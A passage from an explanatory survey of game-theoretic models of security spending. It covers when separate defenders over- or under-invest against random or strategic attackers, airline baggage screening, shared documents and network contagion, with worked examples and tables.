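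Smith, Vorobeychik and Letchford (2014) show in *Multi-Defender security games on networks* that the usual rule can lead to serious under-investment simply because it assumes a single defender. When they use a different equilibrium concept in a model with linked targets, defenders tend to over-invest, even when one defender's protection greatly benefits the others.

Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, propose a pessimistic rule instead, in which each defender assumes that the attacker will choose whichever tied target is worst for that defender. They argue that the defenders may end up far from any equilibrium if several of them rely on the favourable rule and all adjust their guards at once.

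The pessimistic rule doesn't change the result for the five owners. An owner that expects to be attacked if there is a tie has even more reason to break the tie by upgrading, and at full protection it faces the same choice as before. The five can't all be right to expect the worst, or all be right to expect the best, but expecting the worst doesn't leave them unprotected.

Gan and colleagues study a game in which each defender has a fixed number of guards, so the paper has no result about spending. The defenders can place their guards at any target and may value the targets differently. Gan and colleagues prove that an exact equilibrium may not exist and that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. But if every defender wants every attack to fail, an approximate equilibrium exists for any ε above zero. In Lou and colleagues' model with v = 1 and c = 2, by contrast, five defenders who choose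 definite protection levels have no approximate equilibrium with ε below 0.1.

### How much depends on tiny upgrades?

The race continues to full protection because the smallest upgrade diverts the whole attack. To see how much this matters, take the five defenders with v = 3 and c = 1 again, but let them choose only from a limited set of protection levels:

| Levels available | Common levels that are equilibria |
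|---|---|
| 0 or 1 only | 0 and 1 |
| steps of 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
| steps of 0.25 | 0.75 and 1 |
| steps of 0.1 | 0.9 and 1 |
| any level | 1 |

If defenders can buy only full protection or none, an unprotected defender expects to lose 0.6 and would have to pay 1 to avoid that risk. All the defenders therefore stay unprotected, which is also the joint optimum. If half-strength protection is available for 0.5, each defender would rather pay that than risk losing 0.6, and they start competing to be better protected than one another. So over-investment still occurs when protection comes in fairly coarse steps. However fine the steps are, the defenders may still stop one step short of full protection, because the last upgrade costs more than the expected loss it removes. Finer steps move that stopping point closer to full protection.

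The attacker must also be able to detect small differences in protection. Near the top of the race, he has to distinguish a protection level of 0.990 from one of 0.991, and a defender who gets ahead saves less than 0.006. If he shifts only gradually towards weaker targets, a small upgrade benefits a defender much less at every stage.

If the attacker can give up, defenders stop raising their defences sooner, but they may still spend too much. Suppose he attacks only when his chance of success is above 20 per cent. The five defenders then stop at q = 0.8, because nobody attacks and any defender that cut back would become the only target. Together they spend 4 to prevent a loss of 3, while a single owner would still buy no defence.

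All the defenders in these examples are alike. Lou and Vorobeychik acknowledge that they don't know how differences between defenders would affect the result.

### Harm to outsiders and repeated attacks

Harm to outsiders can justify the five defenders' spending, just as counting the customers' lost orders made the two shops' locks worth their price. Suppose that each successful attack in the example with v = 3 and c = 1 also does 4 of harm to outsiders. Doing nothing now costs society 7, while full protection still costs 5, so full protection is the best outcome. The defenders behave as before, because none of them bears the outside harm. Their race to protect themselves still costs them 2 more than doing nothing would, but it now saves society 2 overall.

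In this example, outside harm of 2 is enough to justify full protection. The required harm is nc − v, so it rises with the number of defenders. With twenty defenders instead of five, it would be 17.

Outside harm can also turn over-investment into under-investment. In the example with v = 1 and c = 2, full protection costs 10, so it becomes the best outcome once the outside harm exceeds 9. The separate defenders consider only their own losses, so they still choose a level of about a half, which is now too little even though it was far too much when a breach harmed nobody else.

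The number of attacks matters in a similar way. Suppose the attacker strikes the two weakest of the five targets instead of one. With v = 3 and c = 1, a small upgrade still lets a defender escape attack, so full protection remains the only equilibrium and still costs 5. But without protection the defenders would together lose 6, so a single owner would also buy full protection, and the separate defenders no longer over-invest.

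## What changes when a breach at one defender harms the others?

When harm can spread, as it can between the two shops with a shared cellar, one defender's protection diverts attacks to the others but also benefits them. A good deal of security research starts from that benefit and concludes that defenders who decide separately spend too little. One of the earliest models with this result does not include an attacker who chooses a target.

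### Two airlines and a transferred bag

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, consider airlines that decide separately whether to screen baggage for bombs. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it generally has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. According to Kunreuther and Heal, only El Al did so. Screening therefore protects an airline from bombs in the bags it checks in, but not from bombs that other airlines have let through.

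In their example there are two airlines. An airline that doesn't screen has a 0.2 chance of losing a plane to a bomb it loaded itself, and a 0.1 chance of passing a bomb to the other airline, where it explodes. (These numbers are far too high for real flights, but they make the arithmetic easy.) An explosion costs the airline 1,000, a second one adds nothing to the loss, and screening costs 185. Each airline's expected cost depends on what the other does:

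| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

Screening costs each airline 185. If the other airline screens, screening prevents an expected loss of 200, so it saves the airline 15. If the other doesn't, there is a one in ten chance that the other airline's bomb would destroy the plane anyway, so screening prevents an expected loss of only 180 and leaves the airline 5 worse off. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does. A single owner of both airlines would screen at both, for a total cost of 370 instead of the 560 when neither screens, so the price of anarchy is about 1.5.

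The equilibria depend on the price of screening. Below 180, each airline screens regardless of what the other does. Between 180 and 200, each screens only if it expects the other to. Above 200, neither screens, although at prices up to 280 both would be better off if both did. The airlines can therefore under-invest in this game, but they never over-invest.

Unprotected neighbours do more to weaken a defender's incentive to invest when the threat can copy itself. A bomb explodes only once, so with ten airlines instead of two, the 0.1 chance of passing it on is divided among nine others, and an airline would still screen at any price up to about 181 even if nobody else did. A computer virus can copy itself to every machine on the network. With the same probabilities and ten computers, Kunreuther and Heal's formula puts the most an owner would pay for protection, when nobody else has paid,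 at about 77. With fifty computers it is about 1, because protection would stop only direct infection and the 49 other machines could still pass on a virus. Kunreuther and Heal see the same structure in companies where any one division can bankrupt the whole firm, as a single trader in Singapore bankrupted Barings, a British bank.

Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, let the airlines differ and find that one airline's choice can determine whether the others screen. Suppose two small airlines each have a 0.1 chance of losing a plane to a bomb that didn't come through another airline, and screening would cost each of them 85. A third airline, which doesn't screen, has a 0.25 chance of passing a bomb to each of them. Neither small airline would pay more than 75 for screening, so neither buys it. If the third airline starts to screen, perhaps because a regulator requires it, each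 of the others would pay at least 90, so both screen too.

The policy conclusion from this work is that somebody has to push defenders to spend more. Brookings' *Interdependent Security Implications for Homeland Security Policy and Other Areas* argues more cautiously that governments generally can't leave this kind of security purely to the private market.

### An attacker who picks his way in

Kunreuther and Heal fix both probabilities in advance, so in their model, failing to screen doesn't make a terrorist more likely to approach an airline. They were aware of diversion in the case of theft. If a burglar chooses among n houses at random and one advertises an alarm, the risk to each of the others rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1).

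In their second paper, Heal and Kunreuther call the fixed probabilities a simplification and argue that terrorists look for the airlines with the weakest security. Their example is Pan Am flight 103, which a bomb destroyed over Lockerbie in 1988. The bag containing the bomb was loaded in Malta and transferred through Frankfurt to the Pan Am plane in London. Heal and Kunreuther presume that the bombers chose Malta because its security looked weaker than Pan Am's in London. If they are right, the bombers used one airline's weak security to destroy another airline's plane.

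They then assume that an airline that doesn't screen faces more danger as more of the others screen. If such airlines still receive fewer bombs from others in total, an airline has more reason to screen than it had when the probabilities were fixed. Diversion therefore works against the under-investment that spread causes. A separate calculation is needed to show whether diversion can raise spending above the joint optimum.

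In *Interdependent Defense Games*, Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012) make the attacker a player as well. He can attack at most one site, at a cost, and wants to cause as much damage as possible, including damage that spreads to other sites. When protection is cheap enough relative to the losses, each site protects itself just often enough that he gains nothing on average by attacking it. Suppose an attack costs him 10. A site whose breach would do 100 of damage then protects itself with probability 0.9, so the expected damage from an attack equals his cost. If the breach would also do another 100 of damage elsewhere, the probability rises to 0.95. The owner has to take the damage elsewhere into account, despite not caring about it, because the attacker does care. Chan and colleagues describe the result as an implicit form of cooperation.

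Both sides move at once in this game, so a site can't divert the attacker by showing him a stronger defence. This timing may matter more than the attacker's intelligence. When Chan and colleagues ran one version on a map of 27,106 networks that make up the internet, no network bought any protection. Protection cost only a thousandth of the loss from a breach, but the attacker had spread the chance of his single attack so thinly across the networks that it wasn't worth even that price. De Witte and colleagues cite the paper as finding that over-investment prevails in sparse networks, but such a finding would require comparing the equilibria with a joint optimum, which Chan and colleagues don't do.

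### Documents on other people's computers

De Witte and colleagues do make the comparison, in their model of a network of n parties that store copies of one another's documents. Each party owns one document and loses 1 if the attacker takes it from any computer. It loses nothing if he takes only other parties' documents.

The amount of sharing enters the model through one number, D, the expected number of documents that a party holds, including its own. D is 1 if nobody shares anything and n if everybody holds everything. In a ring of five parties, where each link carries a given document with probability one half, D is 2.75. De Witte and colleagues derive their main formulas for networks in which all parties occupy equivalent positions, so D is the same for each. In these networks, D is also the expected number of parties that hold a copy of any given document.

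A protection level of q again costs αq²/2, with α at least 1. If everybody chooses the same q, the attacker steals (1 − q)D documents on average, whichever party he strikes, and the group spends nαq²/2. A small increase in q saves D documents per unit of protection and costs nαq. The two are equal, and the total is lowest, at

q = D/(αn).

This is the joint optimum for random and strategic attacks alike, since the best plan protects everybody equally in both cases.

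Now let the parties decide separately while the attacker strikes at random. A party's own protection matters to it only if the attacker comes to its door, which happens with probability 1/n, and it then counts only its own document. It therefore stops at

q = 1/(αn).

The jointly optimal level of spending is D times what each party chooses, where D is the number of documents on each computer. A party ignores the other D − 1 documents on its computer because their owners bear that loss, and it can't protect the copies of its own document on other computers. Its spending therefore stays the same however much the parties share, so they under-invest whenever D is above 1, as was long presumed.

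A strategic attacker chooses how likely he is to strike each party. He wants as many documents as possible, but precise targeting is costly: he pays ω/2 times the sum of the squares of his probabilities, with ω at least 1. With five parties and ω = 1, an attack spread evenly over all of them costs him 0.1 and a certain strike on one of them costs 0.5. His best choice gives party i the probability

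1/n − (D/ω)(qᵢ − average q),

as long as this leaves every party some chance of attack. He leans towards the weaker parties without abandoning the stronger ones. If one of five parties raises its protection by 0.1 when D and ω are both 1, the chance that he strikes it falls from 0.20 to 0.12, and the chance for each of the others rises by 0.02. The burglar in the street of shops would have gone next door for any difference at all.

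To find the equilibrium, suppose that everybody has protection q and one party adds a small amount δ. If the attacker strikes that party anyway, the addition may save its document, which is worth δ/n. The addition also moves some of the attack to other parties. That only helps if the party that receives it has no copy of the document, and on average n − D of the parties have none. The gain from diversion works out at (1 − q)D(n − D)δ/(ωn), and the extra protection costs αqδ. Nobody wants to change when the gains equal the cost:

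1/n + (1 − q)D(n − D)/(ωn) = αq,

which gives

q = ((n − D)D + ω)/((n − D)D + αnω).

Sharing affects spending through the product D(n − D). When each party holds more documents, a breach is worth more to the attacker, so he responds more strongly to differences in protection and a party can divert more of the attack by spending. But more copies also leave fewer places to which a party can usefully divert him. The product is largest when D is half of n. When every party holds every document, it is zero, and the parties spend exactly what they would against a random attack.

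### The crossover

With five parties and α and ω both equal to 1, the formulas give these protection levels and total costs, where the total adds the group's spending to the expected number of stolen documents:

| D | q at joint optimum | q, random attack | q, strategic attack | Total cost at joint optimum | Total cost, random attack | Total cost, strategic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
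| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2.40 | 3.30 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 4.10 | 4.10 |

The first row is the pure diversion case, since nobody holds anybody else's document. The parties spend a total of 0.77 in the strategic equilibrium, with an expected loss of 0.44, compared with 0.10 at the joint optimum, where the expected loss is 0.80. They therefore spend an extra 0.67 to reduce the expected loss by 0.36, and the price of anarchy is 1.35.

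As sharing increases, the jointly optimal level of protection rises steadily, while the equilibrium level rises a little and then falls. The two levels cross near D = 3.15. At D = 3, the separate parties come within 0.2 per cent of the lowest possible total cost without coordination, because each ignores both the harm it diverts to others and the copies it protects for them, and these two errors almost cancel out. Beyond the crossover, the parties spend too little. When every party holds every document, a single owner would spend 2.5 to protect every party fully, whereas the separate parties spend 0.1 in total and lose four out of five documents.

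Under-investment is worst where a breach does the most damage, a point De Witte and colleagues stress. High stakes don't make defenders careful in this model, because they mean that each defender's document is on everyone else's computers, where its own spending can't protect it. Lou and colleagues likewise find that defenders tend to over-invest when the links between them are weak. Whether a tax or a subsidy would move a group's spending in the right direction depends on whether the group is over-investing or under-investing.

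When D is above about 2.1, the defenders are better off facing a strategic attacker than a random one. At D = 4, for example, their total cost is 2.55 against a strategic attacker and 3.30 against a random one. A strategic attacker looks for the weakest defender, and fear of becoming his first choice makes the defenders protect one another's documents. When D is below about 2.1, they are better off facing a random attacker.

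The figure of 3.15 is particular to this example. If protection costs twice as much (α = 2), the crossover moves to about 3.8, since the joint optimum halves and equilibrium protection falls by less than half. The number of parties matters much more. With twenty parties the crossover comes at a D of about 15.7, and with a hundred at about 90. In a large group a party still has many neighbours without a copy of its document, even when sharing is heavy, and each of them is somewhere to send the attacker. It would be wrong to read the five-party table as a rule that over-investment ends once a document reaches about 60 per cent of the group. (The comparison keeps ω at 1, while a breach in the larger groups yields many more documents, so targeting becomes cheap relative to what it brings in.)

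De Witte and colleagues prove that separate parties over-invest when documents rarely travel along a link and under-invest when they nearly always do, so there is at least one crossover in between. They also give a condition that guarantees exactly one crossover. The condition is not necessary, since the five-party example fails it at D = 1 and still has a single crossover.

### An attacker who can't aim

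The difference between the strategic equilibrium and the random one depends entirely on ω. De Witte and colleagues use two real attacks to illustrate the ends of the range. The WannaCry ransomware infected about 200,000 computers in 2017, including some belonging to Britain's National Health Service. It got in wherever operators hadn't installed a patch in time. The attackers who stole emails from the US Democratic National Committee in 2016 had chosen that one victim.

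For five parties with α = 1, a higher ω has these effects:

| ω | Equilibrium q at D = 1 | Equilibrium q at D = 3 | Crossover at D of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 1.36 |
| Random attack | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

The joint optimum doesn't depend on ω, so it stays at 0.20 for D = 1 and 0.60 for D = 3. When ω is 10, attacking one party with certainty costs the attacker 4 more than spreading his attacks evenly. A successful breach at D = 3 gains him only 3 documents, so he barely responds to differences in protection, and a party that increases its protection diverts very few attacks to the others. If nobody shares, this removes most of the over-investment. At D = 3, however, the parties' protection falls to less than half the joint optimum, and their total cost rises from 2.10 to 2.35.

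At the other extreme, when α is 1 and D is below n, the formula approaches full protection as ω shrinks towards zero. De Witte and colleagues exclude values of ω below 1, so this extrapolates beyond their result, but the baker and the tailor also ended up at full protection. How much defenders over-invest in any real case therefore depends on how easily attackers can compare them and move between them, which the model takes as given.

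### Unequal positions, fixed sharing and leaks elsewhere

Parties in real networks seldom occupy identical positions. De Witte and colleagues also computed results for a star network of five parties and found the same pattern, with over-investment when documents travel rarely and under-investment when they travel often. The frequency at which over-investment gives way to under-investment differs between the centre and the outer parties. One small star is weak evidence for networks in general, and they offer that extension partly as a conjecture. They also concede that a party must know the shape of the network to choose its protection, and that this information may be hard to get.

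The attacker also strikes only once. More attacks would justify more spending here too. If the attacker struck two of the five parties when nobody shared, the joint optimum would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

In the model, the parties choose how much to protect but not how much to share, even though sharing brings them no benefit. Most organisations would consider that decision first. The attacker's interest in a party depends on the number of documents he expects to get there, which is its own D multiplied by 1 − q. A party that refused to store other people's documents would therefore become a less attractive target, just as it would by protecting itself better. This would still divert the attack to others, but there would be one fewer copy of each refused document to steal, so the documents' owners would get some of the benefit.

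Finally, the model assumes that protection works only at the party the attacker strikes. A party with q = 1 keeps him off its own computer but can still lose its document from somebody else's, much as an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still receive a bomb from another airline. This assumption is reasonable for leaked documents but fits a computer worm less well, because a patched machine resists infection from both the attacker and its neighbours, and may also keep the worm from spreading further. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, whose order of moves de Witte and colleagues borrowed, model protection against this kind of spread, and how much a party's protection is worth to the others then depends on who is connected through it.

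## How do network shape and the number of owners change the result?

*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) studies an infection that spreads through a network. A member with protection level q is immune with probability q. An immune member neither catches the infection nor passes it on, so it also shields the members behind it. The infection starts at one member and reaches everyone connected to that member by an unbroken chain of susceptible members. Each member that catches it loses 1.

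Under this rule, member i catches the infection with probability (1 − qᵢ)Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the chance that the infection reaches i. Rᵢ depends on the other members' protection but not on i's own. The own effect is therefore that member i buys protection until the marginal cost, the price of a little more, equals Rᵢ.

The chance that the infection reaches another member, j, is the chance that it would get there even if i were not in the network, plus (1 − qᵢ)Qⱼᵢ, the chance that it gets there only by passing through i. Acemoglu and colleagues call this second term i's externality on j. A single owner would count this harm too, and would raise i's protection until its marginal cost reached Rᵢ plus the sum of (1 − qⱼ)Qⱼᵢ over all the other members.

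That sum is never negative, so if the others' protection is fixed, i never chooses more than a single owner would choose for it. Some members can still over-invest, because members respond to each other's choices. When i neglects its security, the infection is more likely to reach the members behind it, and they buy more protection. They can end up with more than a single owner would choose for them, even if the infection starts at random.

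### Four defenders doing the work of one

A working paper of the same title, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), illustrates this with a star of five members, in which four outer members are each linked only to a central one. The printed numbers don't give an equilibrium, because an outer member would gain by cutting its protection from 1 to about 0.45. The model also requires a convex cost curve, and the printed one isn't convex. The example works with a simpler cost. Suppose the infection is equally likely to start at any of the five members, full protection costs 0.3, and partial protection costs proportionally less.

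A single owner would protect only the centre. An infection that started at an outer member would then stop there, so the expected number of infections would be 0.8 and the total cost 1.1.

If the members decide separately, one stable outcome is that the outer four buy full protection and the centre buys none. The infection can then reach the centre only by starting there, which has a probability of 0.2, so the centre won't pay 0.3 for protection. Without protection, an outer member would face a 0.2 chance that the infection starts with it and another 0.2 chance that it arrives through the centre. This combined risk of 0.4 exceeds the 0.3 cost, so the outer members keep their protection. The group spends 1.2 instead of 0.3, the expected number of infections falls to 0.2, and the total cost is 1.4.

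The joint optimum is also an equilibrium of this star. If the outer members buy nothing, the infection is certain to reach an unprotected centre, so the centre buys protection. The risk to the outer members is then too low for them to buy their own. The members over-invest only if they settle on a bad equilibrium, and the model does not determine which one they reach.

### Conditions for under-investment

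Acemoglu and colleagues also work out when separate members are sure to protect too little. Their main condition is that the cost curve is "sufficiently convex", meaning that the marginal cost multiplied by (1 − q) always rises with q. A member buys protection until its marginal cost equals Rᵢ, so this product is the member's own chance of infection. Under this condition, a member in more danger buys more protection, but never enough to end up safer than before.

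With such a curve, they prove that the expected number of infections in equilibrium is at least as high as at the joint optimum in these kinds of network:

- trees, which are connected networks without loops
- networks in which all members occupy equivalent positions on average
- groups of the second kind, joined to one another like a tree

The result holds approximately for a large network with few loops. If all positions are equivalent and all members invest the same amount, an ordinary convex curve is enough to guarantee that they never over-invest.

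Sufficient convexity is a demanding condition. A constant price never meets it, and the quadratic cost in de Witte and colleagues' model fails it once q is above one half. The star is a tree, so its outer members could over-invest only because the price was constant. If the marginal cost is instead q/(2(1 − q)), which rises without limit as q approaches 1, the star has only one equilibrium. In that equilibrium the centre chooses q = 0.56, whereas a single owner would set it at 0.78. The outer members' q is about 0.46 in both cases. The expected number of infections is 1.20, compared with 0.82 under a single owner, and almost all of the shortfall in protection is at the centre.

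Acemoglu and colleagues' 2016 paper gives a general account of which members invest less than is jointly optimal. A member is a gatekeeper between two others if every path between them passes through it. The paper shows that when investments are small, a member's own choice depends on how well gatekeepers shield it, whereas the jointly optimal choice depends on how much it shields others. In the paper's simulations, this remains a good approximation for larger investments. In a star network, the centre is the gatekeeper between every pair of outer members, and no outer member is a gatekeeper for anyone.

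### An attacker who chooses where the infection starts

Acemoglu and colleagues then let an attacker see the protection levels and choose where to start the attack. As in de Witte and colleagues' model, precise targeting costs the attacker more than spreading the attack evenly. Without that extra cost, an equilibrium may not exist, as in the case of the five defenders for whom full protection cost more than the loss.

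Their example has two linked defenders with the steep cost curve above. The attacker wants to infect as large a share of the network as possible, and pays ρ²/12 to strike a defender with probability ρ. The model then gives these results:

| | Protection level | Expected infections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate defenders, random attack | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.881 |
| Joint optimum | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.871 |
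| Separate defenders, strategic attack | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.876 |

(The working paper reports 0.66 for the last case but prints the attacker's cost as ρ²/24 in one place and ρ²/20 in another. Those would give levels of about 0.71 and 0.70, so ρ²/12 is probably what it used.)

Two linked defenders form a tree, and the cost curve is sufficiently convex, so they are certain to under-invest when the attack is random. With a strategic attacker, they over-invest instead. If his cost of targeting rose to about 0.16ρ², diversion and spread would cancel out, and above that the defenders would under-invest again. In every case, the waste is at most about 1 per cent of the total cost.

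A neighbour's protection is a reason to invest less against a random attack, but it can be a reason to invest more against a strategic attacker, because it makes the neighbour a less attractive place to start. Acemoglu and colleagues add that an attacker who picks targets by their position in the network, but ignores how well they are protected, has much the same effect as a random one. Such an attacker doesn't start a spending race, because a defender gains by outspending its neighbours only if the attacker responds to protection.

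### Sixty-four targets with one to sixty-four owners

Each defender in these networks owns one target. Lou and colleagues let defenders own many linked targets. This makes the game too complicated to solve by hand, so they compute approximate equilibria.

In Lou and colleagues' model, a successful attack spreads along each link with probability p, and then onwards from every target it affects. Protection lowers the chance that a direct attack succeeds but doesn't stop the spread. They can therefore calculate in advance what each owner would lose if a successful attack began at any given target.

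An optimisation program then finds one owner's best protection levels, given the other owners' levels. It keeps track of which targets the attacker would most prefer, and breaks ties at random as before. The owners take turns to respond, from many starting points. For each set of levels, the method works out the most that any owner could gain by changing its own, and it keeps the set where this gain is smallest. In trials with two owners of ten targets and five owners of twenty, it came closer to equilibrium than four other search methods.

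Lou and colleagues tested three kinds of artificial network, each with 64 targets: a square grid, a network with links placed at random, and one in which a few targets have far more links than the rest. They did 40 runs for each setting. When several owners shared one of the two irregular networks, software divided the targets so that few links ran between owners, because the researchers expect real organisations to own closely connected targets.

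When links are weak (p between 0.1 and 0.3), dividing the targets among a few owners barely changes total welfare. Welfare drops sharply with many owners and is lowest when every target has its own owner. On the grid with p = 0.1, 64 separate owners protect every target, although a single owner would protect none.

This is close to the over-investment found for independent targets, since an owner that diverts the attacker elsewhere is unlikely to be harmed through the links. An owner of several targets has less reason to divert the attacker, because the attacker may move to another of that owner's targets.

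When links are strong, however, a single owner protects a good deal. A few owners can protect far less, but when every target has its own owner, protection is often close to the optimum again. Dividing a network among a few owners can therefore do more harm than giving each target its own.

Lou and colleagues explain the shortfall by noting that the most critical targets tend to lie between different owners' territories. One owner's protection achieves little if the attack can start next door and spread, so each has a reason to protect only if the others do. Owners also gain little from diverting the attacker to someone else's targets. Suppose a breach reaches every other target with probability 0.9. An owner of one target loses 1 if the attacker strikes it and 0.9 on average if he strikes another owner's target. An owner of sixteen loses 14.5 on average in the first case and 14.4 in the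 second. Both save only 0.1 by diverting the attack, but the larger owner may have to strengthen all sixteen targets to do it.

The recovery under extreme division is harder to explain. If all targets are equally weak, an owner of sixteen targets is sixteen times as likely to be attacked as an owner of one, which offsets the higher cost of diverting the attacker. The search method may also matter. Its starting points include "nobody protects" and "everybody protects fully", and both can be close to equilibrium when links are strong. The reported average may therefore depend partly on which of them the search kept. Lou and colleagues show the pattern in graphs but do not estimate how much money owners waste at intermediate levels of division.

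In the same exercise, sections of three real power networks behaved most like the square grid. Over-investment was the main problem even when links were fairly strong, but only with many owners. Most divisions of ownership came close to the optimum. Under-investment appeared in one power network with four owners and p = 0.7.

In the power networks, the best-protected target was often one that joined a small chain of targets to the rest of the network. Its owner probably protects it because a breach there can spread in both directions, which makes it attractive to the attacker. Lou and colleagues say instead that it is protected because a cascade would have to pass through it to reach the chain, but under their own rule protection doesn't stop a cascade.

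### When the attacker cannot see the defences

In the game that Chan and colleagues study, the attacker and defenders move at the same time. An example with ten identical sites shows how much this timing matters. As before, an attack costs the attacker 10, and a breach does 100 of damage at the site he strikes and another 100 in total at the others, whose own protection doesn't reduce that second loss. He doesn't attack if he expects to gain no more than his costs.

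| Price of full protection per site | Protection chosen by a single owner | Separate owners, moving at the same time as the attacker | Separate owners, protection visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

A protection level of 0.95 is just enough to make an attack pointless. At a price of 15, separate owners who can't display their protection buy none. The attacker is equally likely to attack any of the ten sites, so each owner faces a one in ten chance of losing 100, and protection is worth at most 10 to them. A single owner would also count the damage elsewhere and pay up to 20 per site, so the separate owners under-invest.

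If the attacker can see the protection, an owner with less of it than the others is certain to lose 100, so all ten match one another. At a price of 15, this competition brings them to the joint optimum. At a price of 30, they together spend 285 to prevent a single attack that would have cost 200. In this example, separate owners over-invest only when the attacker can see their protection.

At a price of 5, protection is the same in all three columns, but the attacker's behaviour differs. When both sides move at once, he attacks separate owners half the time and a single owner a quarter of the time. He attacks each site just often enough to make its owner indifferent about buying protection. A single owner has more to lose, so a lower chance of attack is enough.

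In the internet version, none of the 27,106 networks bought protection, and the attacker concentrated on about 1,000 of them, each with a similar probability. The lack of protection was specific to one set of costs. When Chan and colleagues instead drew the costs and losses at random, many networks protected themselves with some probability.

### Designing the network as well

The models so far treat the network as given, and most of them give its members no reason to stay connected. In Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal's *Individual Security, Contagion, and Network Design*, a designer first chooses the links. Each member then decides whether to pay a fixed price for perfect protection, and an attacker who sees all this strikes one member. If that member is unprotected, he destroys it and every other unprotected member he can reach without passing through a protected one. Each survivor benefits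 more from belonging to a larger connected group.

Suppose a network has 100 members, and a connected group of x survivors is worth x², or x to each member. If protecting a member costs 30, the best arrangement is a star with only its centre protected. The attacker can then destroy just one outer member, and the network is worth 99² − 30, or 9,771. But if the members decide for themselves, the member about to be attacked would rather pay 30 than lose 99. The attacker then turns to another unprotected member, who makes the same choice, and so on until all 100 have paid. The network is then worth 10,000 − 3,000, or 7,000.

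The designer can do better by sacrificing some members. Suppose she separates 14 of them from the star but leaves them linked to one another. Destroying that group reduces the network's value by 14², or 196, while destroying one outer member of the remaining star reduces it by 86² − 85², or 171. The attacker therefore destroys the 14. Each of them would gain too little from protection to pay 30 for it. The star's outer members are safe without protection, so only its centre pays, and the network is worth 86² − 30, or 7,366.

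If protection costs 150, the problem is under-investment instead. Protecting the centre would still be best for the group, giving a value of 9,651. But no member can gain more than 100 from surviving, so nobody pays for protection, and a single attack destroys the whole star. The designer then does best by splitting the network into two halves, so that the attack destroys only one and leaves a value of 2,500.

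At a price of 30, the members over-protect only if they can predict whom the attacker will strike. If he chose at random among the 99 outer members, protection would be worth only 1 to each, and they would leave protection to the centre. Unlike the shopkeepers, no member can buy slightly more protection than the others, because protection here is all or nothing.

Cerdeiro and colleagues also find that some networks, such as a ring, can end up with either everyone or no one protected. To rule out the second outcome, the designer needs at least one member so critically placed that it would protect itself even if nobody else did. Its protection then makes protection worthwhile for others, and so on through the network. An earlier version of the paper, *Contagion Risk and Network Design*, reports that over-protection disappears when the attack is random, and that the remedy for under-protection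 is then to add links, because members who feel exposed protect themselves.

This remedy works only when somebody designs the network. If members also choose their own links, the losses from separate decisions can grow without limit, according to a follow-up by Goyal and others that Cerdeiro and colleagues cite.

### Why the models disagree

With the five-member star, we can change one assumption at a time. "Constant" below means the original price of 0.3 for full protection, and "steep" means the sufficiently convex curve. The strategic attacker sees all protection levels, can choose its target at no cost, and wants to infect as many members as possible. Total costs are in brackets.

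| Attack | Price | What protection stops | Separate owners | Single owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | constant | direct attack and spread | outer four protect (1.4), or only the centre (1.1) | only the centre protects (1.1) |
| random | steep | direct attack and spread | centre 0.56, others 0.46 (1.65) | centre 0.78, others 0.46 (1.50) |
| random | constant | direct attack only | nobody protects (5.0) | everybody protects (1.5) |
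| strategic | constant | direct attack and spread | everybody protects (1.5) | only the centre protects (1.3) |
| strategic | constant | direct attack only | any level, if all share it (1.5 to 5.0) | everybody protects (1.5) |

How strongly members react to a neighbour's neglect depends on how the cost of protection rises. If each unit of protection costs the same, a small rise in danger can move an outer member from no protection to full protection, so four outer members can end up fully protecting themselves because the centre does not. Such jumps cannot happen when each extra unit costs much more than the last.

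The contagion rule makes a larger difference. If protection also stops the spread, one well-placed defender can protect many members, but the wrong members may invest in protection. If it stops only direct attacks, as in the models of de Witte and colleagues and of Lou and colleagues, no member can shield another from an attack that starts elsewhere. In the star, where a breach anywhere infects everyone, a single owner would then protect all five members, but members that each decided for themselves would not invest in protection against a random attack.

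Timing determines whether a defender can divert the attacker to someone else, and this diversion produces the over-investment in the fourth row. In the last row, the same attacker doesn't lead members to outspend each other, because a member that diverts him catches the infection anyway. Each member is willing to match the others' protection but gains nothing by exceeding it, so they can be stuck with no protection even though full protection would cost them less than a third as much.

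## Who pays to protect a system that everyone shares?

Suppose the baker and the tailor keep their takings in a single safe, $10,000 from each shop, and the burglar is certain to go for it. A safe that always stops him costs $12,000, and weaker ones cost proportionally less. If the baker spends $1,200, the burglar's chance of failing rises by 10 percentage points, which saves each shop $1,000 on average. The baker would spend more than she saves, so she buys no protection, and neither does the tailor. Together they lose $20,000, whereas a landlord who bore both losses would have bought the $12,000 safe.

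When two owners share a safe, improving it can't send the burglar next door the way a better lock on one house did. Each owner pays the full cost of any improvement they make but gets only half the benefit, so both under-invest, and the price of anarchy is about 1.67.

### How contributions combine

The size of the problem depends on how the users' contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) applies them to computer systems and illustrates them with a walled city. Under *total effort*, the wall is as strong as all the builders' work added together. Under *weakest link*, the city is only as safe as the lowest stretch of its wall. Under *best effort*, which Hirshleifer calls best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

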